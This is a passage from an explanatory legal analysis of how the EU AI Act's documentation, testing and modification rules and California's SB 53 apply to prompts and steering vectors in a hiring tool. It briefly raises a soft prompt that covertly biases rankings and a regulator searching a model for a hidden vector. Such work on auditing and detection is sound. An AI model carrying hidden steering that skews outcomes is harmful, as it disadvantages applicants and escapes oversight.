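What a provider must document about its data depends on what counts as training. The Act defines training data as data used for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". The numbers in a soft prompt are clearly learnable parameters, so the texts used to fit them have to meet the Act's quality criteria for training data, as do the examples used to fit a steering vector by gradient descent. A steering vector made by averaging and subtracting activations is harder to classify. The examples used to optimize a hard prompt or choose a steering coefficient look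 more like validation data, whose uses under the Act include tuning "non-learnable parameters". A company that writes its prompt by hand has only test data of its own to document, though the open model it uses was trained on data.

Annex IV's testing entry may be the most useful for the soft prompt. It requires information on potentially discriminatory impacts, and testing the rankings could expose a biased prompt like the one Khashabi and colleagues imagined, whatever its nearest words are. The company may need to know which applicants belong to which group to run the test. The July amendment lets providers process such sensitive data to detect bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

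Annex IV still doesn't require the minimum record for any of the artifacts. It calls for descriptions, so the company could describe a soft prompt accurately without including the matrix itself. The company could also describe a system prompt without quoting it, although pasting in the text would be easier. High-risk systems must log events automatically, but the Act doesn't specifically require this company's logs to include the prompt or the coefficient behind each ranking.

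The Act requires a company to assess its tool again after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company that documents and tests coefficients from 1.5 to 2.5 in its original assessment can adjust the coefficient within that range without a new assessment. Moving to 5 could well be a substantial modification, given Hewitt's results.

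Tools already on sale before December 2, 2027 are exempt from most of these duties unless their design changes significantly afterward. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new paragraph in a system prompt is a significant change, and companies with older tools will have a strong incentive to argue that it isn't. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

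The company may also need help from the model's developer. The amended Article 25 requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that a high-risk provider needs. It exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. But a company that downloads weights from a public website may never have spoken to the developer. The rule could matter more to an operator that buys hosted steering for a closed model, because the operator would need the host to disclose the layer, the coefficient and the source of the vector.

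### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't mention prompts or steering vectors, so it is unclear whether adding one at run time would ever require a new report.

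Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. But SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 92, so it would not help a state regulator who wanted to look inside a model for a hidden vector.
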